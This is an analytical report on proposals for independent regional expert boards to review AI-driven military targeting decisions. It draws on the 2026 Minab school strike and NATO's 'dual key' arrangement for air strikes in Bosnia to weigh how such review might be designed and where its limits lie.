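# Human review of critical AI-based military decisions by independent regional expert boards: design options and limits

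## What the proposal is and how armed forces decide to strike

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, rank them and, in some weapons, attack them without human approval. One proposed safeguard would require a board of independent experts from the region to review any critical military decision that an AI system makes alone. No such board exists, and the idea has no identifiable author. Most of the design is still unspecified, and nearly every important term in it has more than one possible meaning.

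Review can happen at three points. In system review, experts examine a weapon or a piece of software, along with its rules of use, before troops receive it. Prior review must finish before a decision takes effect, and a board doing it might also have the power to suspend the decision until then. After-the-fact review looks at a decision that a person or a machine has already carried out. The proposed board would consist of experts from the states of a region, all outside the military chain of command.

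How much such a board could add depends on what armed forces already check.

### From intelligence to attack

The targeting process runs from intelligence about a site or person to an authorised attack and the assessment of its result. Countries divide the process into different steps. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American version in detail.

Targeting begins with a commander's objectives. Intelligence analysts study the adversary's systems, such as its air defences or fuel supply, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. When they choose a particular building, vehicle or person, they open an electronic folder and nominate it as a target. The folder must hold a minimum of information before the target joins a list of candidates.

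Two checks follow. In the first, called vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command consider whether the site is what the folder describes. This is the closest the American process comes to outside review, but it is weak because it is optional and its findings do not bind the commander. Commanders request vetting for targets that they think analysts may have misidentified, or that may serve civilians as well as soldiers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. In the second check, called validation, a board that works for the commander checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies, but it covers only the places that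 someone has added to it.

A legal adviser on the commander's staff reviews the choice of target and of forces. In British practice, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a commentary on AI in targeting, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. A lawful strike may still wreck ceasefire talks, for example.

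Specialists then match a weapon to the target, and trained staff estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for that theatre of war, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise the commander approves a ranked list of targets, and units receive their orders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the standard planning cycle for daily air sorties at 72 hours.

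Armed forces use a faster process for unexpected targets, usually within the current 24-hour period. Crews and staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to attack, carry out the attack, and assess the result. The same standards apply in principle, though the target folder may hold less detail when the aircraft releases its weapon. After any attack, analysts estimate the damage to the target and the harm to civilians and recommend whether to strike again.

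AI now has a role at most of these points. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) find reported or near-term uses at every phase from target identification onwards. They judge that using AI to set a campaign's goals is still mostly an aspiration.

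The best-documented example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models search satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Language models suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

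CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, cites an official figure of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions with no loss of rigour, but it relies partly on Palantir's own documents and gives no error rate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

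### What the law asks of an attacker

Three duties in the laws of war run through all of these steps, and any reviewer would have to apply them.

Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives and fighters apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former, so a house does not become a lawful target just because it stands beside a barracks.

Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (treaty wording quoted in Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The test concerns what the commander could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone does not show whether the attack was proportionate. No formula converts lives into military advantage, and Dorsey worries that AI will encourage staff to act as if one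 did.

The duty of precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low, including in their choice of weapon. The word "feasible" allows for haste in an emergency, but Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force that deliberately shortens its own time for checking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse.

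Board members from different countries may interpret these duties differently. NATO (2016) set out distinction and precaution in a single paragraph of its targeting doctrine, and the United States entered a reservation because, in its view, the duty to minimise harm to bystanders derives from proportionality, not distinction. An outsider could also judge some duties better than others. Dated photographs may show whether a building is a school, and a log can show whether anyone looked at them, but the attacker's own staff will nearly always know more than an outsider about the military advantage of destroying the building.

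### When a machine decides alone

An AI-only decision takes effect without any person having judged the particular case. In an AI-proposed decision, a machine recommends an action and a person approves it before anything happens. The distinction is less clear when applied to real equipment.

The American Patriot missile-defence system, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. The same battery can therefore switch between AI-proposed and AI-only decisions, and a rule that listed products by name would miss the change. An operator in auto-fire mode may still watch and be able to intervene. Military writers call this being "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where a person takes a direct part. Even then, the decision is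 AI-only unless the operator had time to consider that particular missile or aircraft.

The Patriot raises a further difficulty because automatic weapons need not use AI. Blanchard and Bruun note that some classifications of autonomous weapons include landmines. It would be odd if a board could review learning software but not an older program that makes the same choice, so it makes sense to define "AI" broadly, as any software that selects the target.

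A drone that loses contact with its operator is a harder case. Suppose the operator sends it to look for artillery in a certain area for one hour. The radio link fails, and the drone finds an object that matches its target profile and attacks. People chose the type of target, the area and the time, but nobody judged this object, so the decision is AI-only. If the operator had marked one particular gun before the link failed, a person would have judged the case, although the facts may be out of date if, for example, a family has since taken shelter beside the gun. In both versions, no board could recall the drone or suspend the attack after contact is lost. Any prior review would therefore have to take place before launch, when the board could examine the mission but no target had yet been identified.

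The third test is a commander who approves a list that a machine has ranked. Formally this is an AI-proposed decision, but if the commander approves forty entries in a few minutes, it is doubtful that anyone has judged each case. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, makes careful judgement even less likely. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" assumes a benefit to human judgement that may be missing. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times.

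Whether the proposal would have much effect depends on how one classes this commander. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, as quoted by CSET. Taken at face value, his statement means that a board reviewing only decisions made by AI alone would have no cases from that campaign, which has made the most visible use of AI targeting. If the board also reviewed decisions proposed by AI, it would have thousands of cases within days. A middle course would treat an approval as real only if the record shows that the person had the time, information and authority to refuse.

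### "Critical", "independent" and "regional"

A workable definition would count a decision as critical if an error could kill people, start or widen a war, or disable services that civilians depend on. That is broad, since most air strikes could kill people. American nuclear policy uses the term much more narrowly. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), it bars federal agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions "critical" to a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. A middle option is a threshold of expected civilian harm, like the one that already sends some American targets up to the Secretary of Defense. However, this threshold relies on the estimate in the file. If the file lists a school as a military building, as may have happened before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the estimate will be too low and the case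 will never reach the board.

"Independent" must mean at least that board members take no orders from the commander whose decision they review. American intelligence agencies meet that standard when they vet a target, although they serve the same government as the commander. A stricter definition would exclude serving officials of the attacking state, and the strictest would also exclude its nationals and those of its allies. The stricter the definition, the harder it is to show members secret intelligence. If the state insists on giving members security clearance first, it also gains some control over who serves on the board.

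"Regional" could refer to the attacker's region, the target's region, or both. For neighbours such as India and Pakistan, the regions are the same. For an American strike on Iran, a board from the attacker's region would have Canadians and Mexicans, while one from the target's region would have Iraqis, Turks and citizens of the Gulf states. Experts from near the target are more likely to know the language and the town, and perhaps which building became a clinic last year, but their governments also tend to have a stake in who wins. A mixed board would spread the bias without removing it, and would need rules for a tie.

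### One decision before a board

Suppose a state at war lets its patrol drones attack rocket launchers in a border strip without human approval. One drone's software classifies a covered truck, parked beside a row of workshops, as a launcher. The software's estimate of the number of people nearby exceeds a limit in the rules, which triggers the review. The drone circles while a file goes to the board's duty room.

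Five people are on duty: a former targeting officer, a lawyer, an image analyst, a software engineer and someone who knows the district. The file holds the images with their dates, the software's classification and its confidence, any other intelligence on the truck, the no-strike list for the area, the proposed weapon and the civilian-harm estimate. The analyst wants to know whether the workshops are open at that hour, but that information isn't in the file.

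The truck may leave at any moment, so the rules give the board twenty minutes to clear the strike, forbid it, or hold it until someone has looked at the workshops. A weaker board could only give advice. What happens if the board runs out of time matters as much as who sits on it. If the strike lapses, the board can block it by being slow. If the strike goes ahead, the attacker can avoid a ruling by sending cases that are too hard to settle in twenty minutes. A clerk records the file as the members saw it, the time of each step, the votes and the reasons, and later the result of any attack.

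Once five people have judged the truck, the decision is no longer AI-only, because the board has supplied the human approval that the army had left out. The army could have restored that approval more simply by putting one of its own officers back in charge of the drone. Prior review by a board offers more independence than such an officer would, and perhaps more local knowledge, but it takes longer and reduces secrecy.

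Anyone designing such a board would have to choose when it reviews, what power it has, who its members are and which decisions reach it. Timing comes first because an expert with weeks to study a system can ask questions that a duty member with twenty minutes cannot. States that carry out legal reviews of new weapons already do some of that longer work. The board's power could range from publishing an opinion to suspending an attack, and a state at war will find it harder to accept a board with more power. Decisions about membership include who appoints the members and what they may see. The rule for which decisions reach the board matters, but so does who applies it, since an armed force that applies the rule to its own decisions can keep a case from the board by recording that a person approved it. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons have concentrated on machines that attack without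 human intervention, so they largely leave out cases where a commander works from a ranked list of targets.

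## The Minab school strike: many human reviewers, one wrong record

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on a school morning. The school was on a target list that American commanders were using and that software had helped to rank. Several groups of people had reviewed the target, and none had stopped the strike. This makes it a hard test for the proposed board, which would add one more group of reviewers.

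Most of what the public knows about the review comes from anonymous officials who described the Pentagon's internal inquiry to Bloomberg, in an article the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report by late October, so outsiders could not check the officials' account against it.

Counts of the dead differ, and the one from Airwars is the firmest because it rests on named individuals. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (2026). Minab's prosecutor gave a figure of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, as Shalev (2026) reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders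 Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. UN investigators wrote of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media gave the highest count, which Aydogan (2026) reports as 168 children and 14 teachers in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, though other reports give 168 as state media's figure for all the dead.

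### How the school stayed on the list

The school building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Military Times reports that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall going up between the school and the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had its own website and posted on social media.

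An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to Bloomberg, the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies the targeting staff, and that database still listed the building as a Guard facility. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had recognised the school about seven years earlier, and that the people who develop targets did not know of it.

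The record was also visibly old. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records needed a fresh check, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources gave "expediency" as the reason, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. According to Aydogan's summary of the same report, analysts had been updating the records before the war but started with mobile and more dangerous targets, so many fixed sites had not been rechecked when the attack began. That order makes military sense because a missile launcher can move overnight, but the record of a fixed site can also become wrong if the building's use changes.

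The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first strike, and after talks with Iran collapsed, staff had only days to assess and approve the 1,000 or more targets of the first 24 hours, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, ranked the Guard's navy high among its objectives. Its staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System along with other candidates, still under the old classification, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. With Maven, much of the work of preparing such lists took minutes, compared with hours in past conflicts.

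The recommendation then went through the usual chain of people, from intelligence analysts and imagery specialists to lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Pentagon investigators found high confidence in the military classification all along this chain, according to The New Indian Express. Reviewers normally check planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and anyone who sees something odd can ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone asked. Albergotti argues that reviewers who did not compare pictures had little reason to doubt the label. That view seems generous given the football pitch, but people hurrying through a long list may not have looked at the ground around the building.

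### The team that did not look

Nobody from Centcom's civilian-harm team reviewed the site. The Pentagon had built up such teams after August 2021, when an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. About 200 people worked on the programme at its height, including some 30 at a coordinating centre near the Pentagon, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of it. Bloomberg's sources say the cuts removed about 90% of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people, and reduced Centcom's team from ten to one. ProPublica's sources say Centcom refilled "a handful" of its posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may have been somewhat larger on the day of the strike.

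Staff numbers were only part of the reason. Officials also decided to leave the group out of planning, which broke no rule because its review had become routine but was never mandatory. The Pentagon says it is reorganising this work and has moved it directly into the combat commands, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Critics of the old programme argued that the laws of war and the targeting process already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders slow to adapt.

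Former staff told ProPublica that, under the old procedure, the team would have started months earlier, mapping where Iranian civilians lived and moved and updating the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, a former official in the programme, told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date and that the cuts stopped the work of updating it. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not tell whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about Minab. Still, those checks were probably the best chance of catching the error, because the team would have begun with a map of the town rather than with the target folder, as everyone else did.

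The team is the nearest American equivalent to the proposed board, although it worked inside the command and was not independent of it. What happened to it shows that founding a board by law may not protect it. The Pentagon cannot formally close the coordinating centre without Congress's consent, yet Bryant says the centre has no mission, mandate or budget.

### Competing explanations

Early reports conflicted about what the planners thought they were hitting. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in March that the target list identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Later accounts mostly agree that an outdated record listed the building as a Guard facility, but they disagree about who should have noticed the error.

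Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officers, blame the thousands of staff who gather intelligence and build target lists over decades. They also think AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have revealed the school. Everything reported since March supports the first claim, but the second is a guess. Maven did process the site, and there are no reports that it flagged the building's identification as doubtful, possibly because nobody had set it up to check.

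The officials who spoke to Bloomberg describe an accumulation of smaller failures, AI among them. They said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they did not know why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of such tools often form their own ideas of what the software does.

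These positions are compatible. Software can meet every term of its contract and still weaken a review if its users believe it performs a check that it does not. Maven also made the pace possible. Planners working by hand would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets in days, and a shorter list would have left more time for each record. But the demand for so many targets came from the administration.

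CNN's account suggests a different failure, in which commanders saw warnings and went ahead. If so, they accepted a risk, and a more observant analyst below them would have changed nothing. If the staff at every stage believed the label, as the officials cited by Bloomberg suggest, the problem was the information they had. Both accounts may be true, since commanders could have waived the warnings for a whole batch of records while the staff handling Minab saw no reason to doubt the label. The first failure calls for someone with the power to stop a strike, and the second calls for better sources.

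### Why extra reviewers add so little

A small model makes the second problem clearer. Suppose that a target folder contains an error. With probability q, nothing in the folder would reveal the error, however carefully someone read it. Otherwise the error is visible, and each reviewer misses it with probability m. If k reviewers work independently, the probability that all of them miss the error is

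q + (1 − q)m^k

The first term covers hidden errors, which every reviewer misses. The second covers visible errors, which get through only if every reviewer fails to spot them. Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term.

If q = 0.5 and m = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, one reviewer lets through 70% of errors, three let through 53%, and ten still let through half. The right-hand column below shows the results if better sources reduce the share of hidden errors to a fifth.

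| Number of reviewers | Errors missed if q = 0.5 | Errors missed if q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 3 | 53% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 20% |

One reviewer with better sources does about as well as three with the old folder.

Even these figures overstate how many errors a real chain of review catches, because they assume that the reviewers judge independently. A lawyer who knows that the analysts have already cleared a building has less reason to check it carefully, and automation bias has the same effect. In the extreme case, everyone follows the first reviewer, and three people miss 70% of errors, the same as one would. Haste makes review worse still by raising m.

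Whether the Minab error counts as hidden depends on what the reviewer could consult. The analyst's 2019 note was in another system, so someone reading only the folder could not have seen it. Anyone with a recent image and the time to study it could have seen the playground, and anyone who searched for the school's website could have found it. So q depends partly on how the review is designed, and an organisation can lower it by letting reviewers look outside the folder or requiring them to.

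A regional board that received the same folder as Centcom's lawyers would have been one more reviewer working from the same wrong record. Its members would not have answered to the commander who was in a hurry, so their independence would have helped in the case that the model omits, where a reviewer sees the problem but approves the strike anyway.

### Two inquiries, one of them secret

Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By early March, a preliminary review had found this likely. Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command had carried out the strike, then ordered a full inquiry, and in the summer his command was also reviewing the findings. In May, Cooper told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, the closest thing to an admission so far. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States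 had done it.

In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By then, both houses of Congress were working on provisions to force its release. After the 2021 Kabul strike, by contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The two cases could differ because disclosure is largely at the Pentagon's discretion. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after grave harm to civilians.

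The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran conducted the other inquiry. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters, so it already existed when the war began. Its three members come from Bangladesh, Argentina and South Africa, according to *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) by the activist site YAC News, which quotes the report at length. Like the proposed board, the mission is independent and expert, but it reviews events after they happen, and none of its members comes from Iran's region.

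The mission published its findings on 17 September, more than six months after the strike. It had interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments or footage of them. It concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building itself, which rules out a stray missile. The first missile struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, to which children had since moved.

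The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* quotes the mission as saying that the American failure to update its databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". According to the mission, the United States knew of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission is not a court, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

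The mission's evidence about the building is strong, because outsiders can identify murals, school signs and a playground from photographs. It is much harder for them to establish what the planners knew, and Washington did not answer three letters from the mission, Shalev reports. CNN's report that warnings were overridden supports the finding of recklessness, while the high confidence described by officials cited by Bloomberg fits it less well. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had not properly verified it, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the old classification was not the whole reason for the strike. The Pentagon's report may well explain what else led to it.

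The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and a White House spokeswoman said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights". A board set up without the attacker's consent could expect a similar response. It could publish, but would have no access to the logs that show who saw which warning.

### Software that checks the file again

Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a later Bloomberg report. The software now re-examines the intelligence behind a target, flags inconsistencies and helps analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. Centcom has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar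 with the work told Bloomberg that the rechecks had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many errors they miss.

In the model, software that only rereads the folder is another reviewer with the same limits. Adding open-source material is more promising because it can reveal hidden errors. Software can also review 1,000 targets in a day, which no human panel could do carefully.

One weak point is that Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it finds that a barracks has become a clinic, a person must still update the master record, and this is the step that failed in 2019. The other weak point is staff trust in Maven. Some staff expected it to catch outdated records before it had any such function, and they are likely to rely on it more now, so they would need to know how accurate it is. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven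 identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software has changed a great deal since then, and recognising a vehicle is a different task from noticing that a building has changed hands, so these figures are a poor guide to whether Maven would do well or badly at catching outdated records.

Outside experts could help test how well the software detects outdated records. They could compile a list of a few hundred places whose use has changed over the past decade, give the software the outdated records, and count how many it flags. This system review would not require access to a live target list, and the experts could take months to do it.

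### Would the board have seen this case?

The narrow version of the proposal would not have covered the Minab strike, because it applies only to AI-only decisions and people approved the target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. Pentagon officials insist, however, that the software does not select targets independently. The retired general David Petraeus, speaking as an outsider, said in October that he believes a human made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). No published evidence contradicts this, so the strike was at most an AI-proposed decision.

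The broader rule, which discounts an approval given without the time, information and authority to refuse, might also have missed the Minab strike. The commanders had the authority. They were short of time, but so was everyone working on the list. The paperwork would have shown a classified site and several confident reviewers. Requiring the information to be correct would make every mistaken strike count as an AI-only decision, including those in which AI had no part. In 2015, for example, an American gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour and killed 42 people because the strike team had mistaken the building for a Taliban target.

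A rule that triggered review based on the state of the evidence would have worked better here than one based on the use of AI. It could require review of any fixed site whose record nobody had recently compared with new imagery and public sources. If CNN is right, the targeting systems already marked records of this kind, so the trigger would have been very easy to build. But following the rule would have delayed a large part of the opening target list, since much of the intelligence behind it was more than ten years old, according to Aydogan.

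If the file had reached the board anyway, its members would have needed no special expertise to find the most useful facts about the school. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings, and investigators cited by ProPublica found maps that had marked the building as a school since at least 2013. Any competent researcher with an internet connection, from any region, could have warned that the building was a school.

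A union representative who taught in Iran for 18 years told the Associated Press that Shajareh Tayyebeh is the name of more than 30 Iranian schools, set up for children whose families have close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. A regional expert who knew this would have had reason to search for schools beside other Guard bases as well, and could have warned about a whole class of targets at once.

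The obstacle is secrecy. The United States was planning a surprise attack and would hardly have shown its target list to experts from Iraq or the Gulf states a few days beforehand. A regional panel could instead compile the locations of schools, hospitals and shelters in peacetime and give them to every armed force that might fight in the region, without seeing any targets. It would have to verify the entries, because a government could register a barracks as a school. It would also have to finish before a war began, because once the bombing started, Iran shut down the internet and families in Minab feared punishment for speaking out. The attacker would still have to load the list into the database that its targeting staff use.

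## Bosnia, 1993 to 1995: when NATO air strikes needed UN approval

Nobody outside the American chain of command could have stopped the strike on Minab. During the war in Bosnia, however, NATO aircraft could bomb targets only if both NATO and the United Nations agreed, an arrangement that officials called the "dual key". It is probably the closest precedent for a review board that can hold up an attack, although the diplomats and generals who held the UN's key were running a peacekeeping force whose own soldiers were in danger.

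The war began in April 1992. Starting a year later, the UN Security Council declared six besieged towns "safe areas", including Sarajevo, Srebrenica and Gorazde. Most of the people in them were Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), and the Bosnian Serb army under General Ratko Mladić was besieging the towns. The UN's peacekeepers were too few and too lightly armed to hold them, so the Council relied on NATO aircraft to make up for this.

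### Who held the UN's key

Under the original procedure, NATO's council had to agree unanimously to a request for air strikes, and then the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had to approve at least the first use, according to The Independent's *Bosnia*. The UN and NATO set out the dual key in a secret agreement in late 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995).

Boutros-Ghali was slow to delegate his authority to approve air attacks. General Jean Cot, the French commander of the UN force, asked for that authority for six months and then complained in public. By Cot's own account, this led Boutros-Ghali to seek his dismissal. *Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam, 2003), a history of the air operations by an American air force officer, recounts this from interviews with the commanders. In February 1994 Boutros-Ghali delegated approval of close air support to Yasushi Akashi,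 his special representative in Zagreb. Close air support meant attacking forces that were firing on peacekeepers at that moment, whereas "air strikes" meant a wider attack on a set of targets.

A request from Srebrenica had to pass through three headquarters. The battalion commander telephoned or faxed it to the sector headquarters in Tuzla, which sent it to the UN command for Bosnia in Sarajevo. Sarajevo then sent it to Zagreb, where the force commander advised Akashi. Officers at any level could send it back. Bucknam writes that NATO had very little to decide, because aircraft flew to the area while the request was still moving up the UN chain.

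The first test came on 12 March 1994, when Serb gunners fired on French peacekeepers near Bihać. Two aircraft were overhead within minutes, and a gunship later replaced them and kept a Serb gun in its sights. Akashi had the authority to approve the attack, but he consulted UN headquarters in New York and tried to telephone the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić. Akashi gave his approval at about midnight, several hours after the request. By then the gunship had left. When it came back, the controllers on the ground could not confirm that its crew had found the right gun, so it did not fire.

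Two weeks earlier, NATO had shot down four Serb jets that were violating the no-fly zone over Bosnia. That decision did not need UN approval, and the engagement took about 15 minutes. The comparison somewhat favors NATO, because the jets were plainly breaking the rules and shooting them down put few people on the ground at risk.

The UN could also approve air attacks quickly. Cot's successor, General Bertrand de Lapresle, had watched the Bihać episode and concluded that he should never surprise Akashi with a decision, so he kept Akashi informed of events and explained how an air attack could be stopped. When the Serbs attacked Gorazde in April, Akashi gave his approval on the afternoon of the 10th. American aircraft dropped their bombs at about 18:25, after bad weather had hidden the first target.

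The Serbs responded four days later by taking about 150 UN personnel hostage, according to *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), the UN Secretary-General's report to the General Assembly. A Serb missile then brought down a NATO aircraft whose pilot had made several passes, at the UN's request, to confirm that a tank was attacking. NATO's regional commander told the UN that he would approve no more attacks on single tanks and guns, so NATO, too, was prepared to block some strikes. In May 1995, air strikes on an ammunition depot at Pale led the Serbs to take many more hostages, and the UN did not recover the last of them until 18 June.

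### Srebrenica, 6 to 11 July 1995

The Dutch battalion that took over in Srebrenica in January 1995 had about 600 people there, roughly half of them infantry. By July there were fewer, because the Serbs had stopped soldiers from returning after leave. The UN report's chapter on the attack, reprinted online as the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999), traces each request for air support through the chain of command.

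At 12:55 on 6 July, a Serb tank fired on a Dutch observation post. Within about an hour the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Karremans, asked for close air support by telephone. Staff in Tuzla approved the request and passed it on. In Sarajevo the UN commander was on leave, and his chief of staff, the Dutch general Cees Nicolai, discouraged the request. He believed it did not meet the force commander's rule that air power was a last resort. Staff in Zagreb apparently agreed with him. The shelling stopped later that afternoon, and 7 July was fairly quiet.

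On 8 July the Serbs hit the same post again. Karremans repeated his request in the early afternoon, and Nicolai again discouraged it, preferring to withdraw the crew. Serb soldiers walked into the post at 14:26. Boutros-Ghali met Akashi and the UN's senior commanders in Geneva that day, but none of them mentioned the attack because they didn't know how serious it was.

They found out by telephone at 08:40 on 9 July. When Akashi returned to Zagreb, an aide told him that no request for air support had arrived. Sarajevo had stopped both requests before they reached Zagreb. By evening the Serbs were a kilometre from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. Akashi and the force commander, the French general Bernard Janvier, ordered the Dutch to block the roads into town and warned the Serbs that an attack on this blocking position would bring in NATO aircraft. Sarajevo sent Zagreb a written request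 with a list of targets, to be used if the Serbs ignored the warning.

They ignored it on 10 July. Serb infantry appeared above the town at about 18:30, the Dutch fired flares and shot over their heads, and Karremans asked for air support. The UN headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved. NATO had aircraft that could fly at night and be ready within an hour. Janvier met his staff at 19:55 and said there were no targets, but one of his officers replied that they had identified two tanks and artillery. At about 21:35 Janvier was still weighing whether to act at once or wait for daylight. He chose to wait after Karremans sent a message that the position could hold and that air support would not be useful that night, but that he wanted it ready by 06:00.

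The next morning went as follows.

| Time on 11 July | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00 | Tuzla tells the Dutch that NATO aircraft will be over 40 targets at 06:50 |
| 06:00 | NATO aircraft are in the air, waiting for a request |
| 07:00 | The Dutch are in their bunkers, waiting for air strikes that nobody has ordered |
| 07:45 | The Dutch apparently send a request for close air support |
| 10:00 | A request reaches Sarajevo, and staff ask for more targets; at about this time the aircraft leave for Italy to refuel |
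| 10:45 | Sarajevo confirms that it is forwarding the request to Zagreb |
| 11:00 | The Serbs resume their attack |
| 12:17 | Akashi approves |
| 14:07 | A Serb flag goes up over a bakery in the town |
| 14:40 | Two aircraft drop two bombs |

The Serbs then threatened to kill their Dutch prisoners and to shell the crowd of refugees. The Dutch defence minister, Joris Voorhoeve, telephoned Akashi to ask him to halt the strikes because Serb and Dutch soldiers were too close together, and Akashi agreed. Over the following days the Serbs murdered up to 8,000 men and boys. Twenty years later a former air force officer told the newspaper De Telegraaf that Voorhoeve had also ordered him to ring the UN and cancel all air strikes (DutchNews.nl, *Former defence minister did call off Srebrenica air strikes*, 2015).

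### Slow procedure or a decision to refuse

According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015), former decision-makers who met in 2015 agreed that the "cumbersome" dual key had hampered the response. This is partly right for 11 July. Four and a half hours passed between the first request that morning and Akashi's approval. Someone between Sarajevo and Srebrenica had misunderstood which kind of air attack NATO was preparing. One request was then held up for about half an hour in Tuzla, either because it was incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax line was down.

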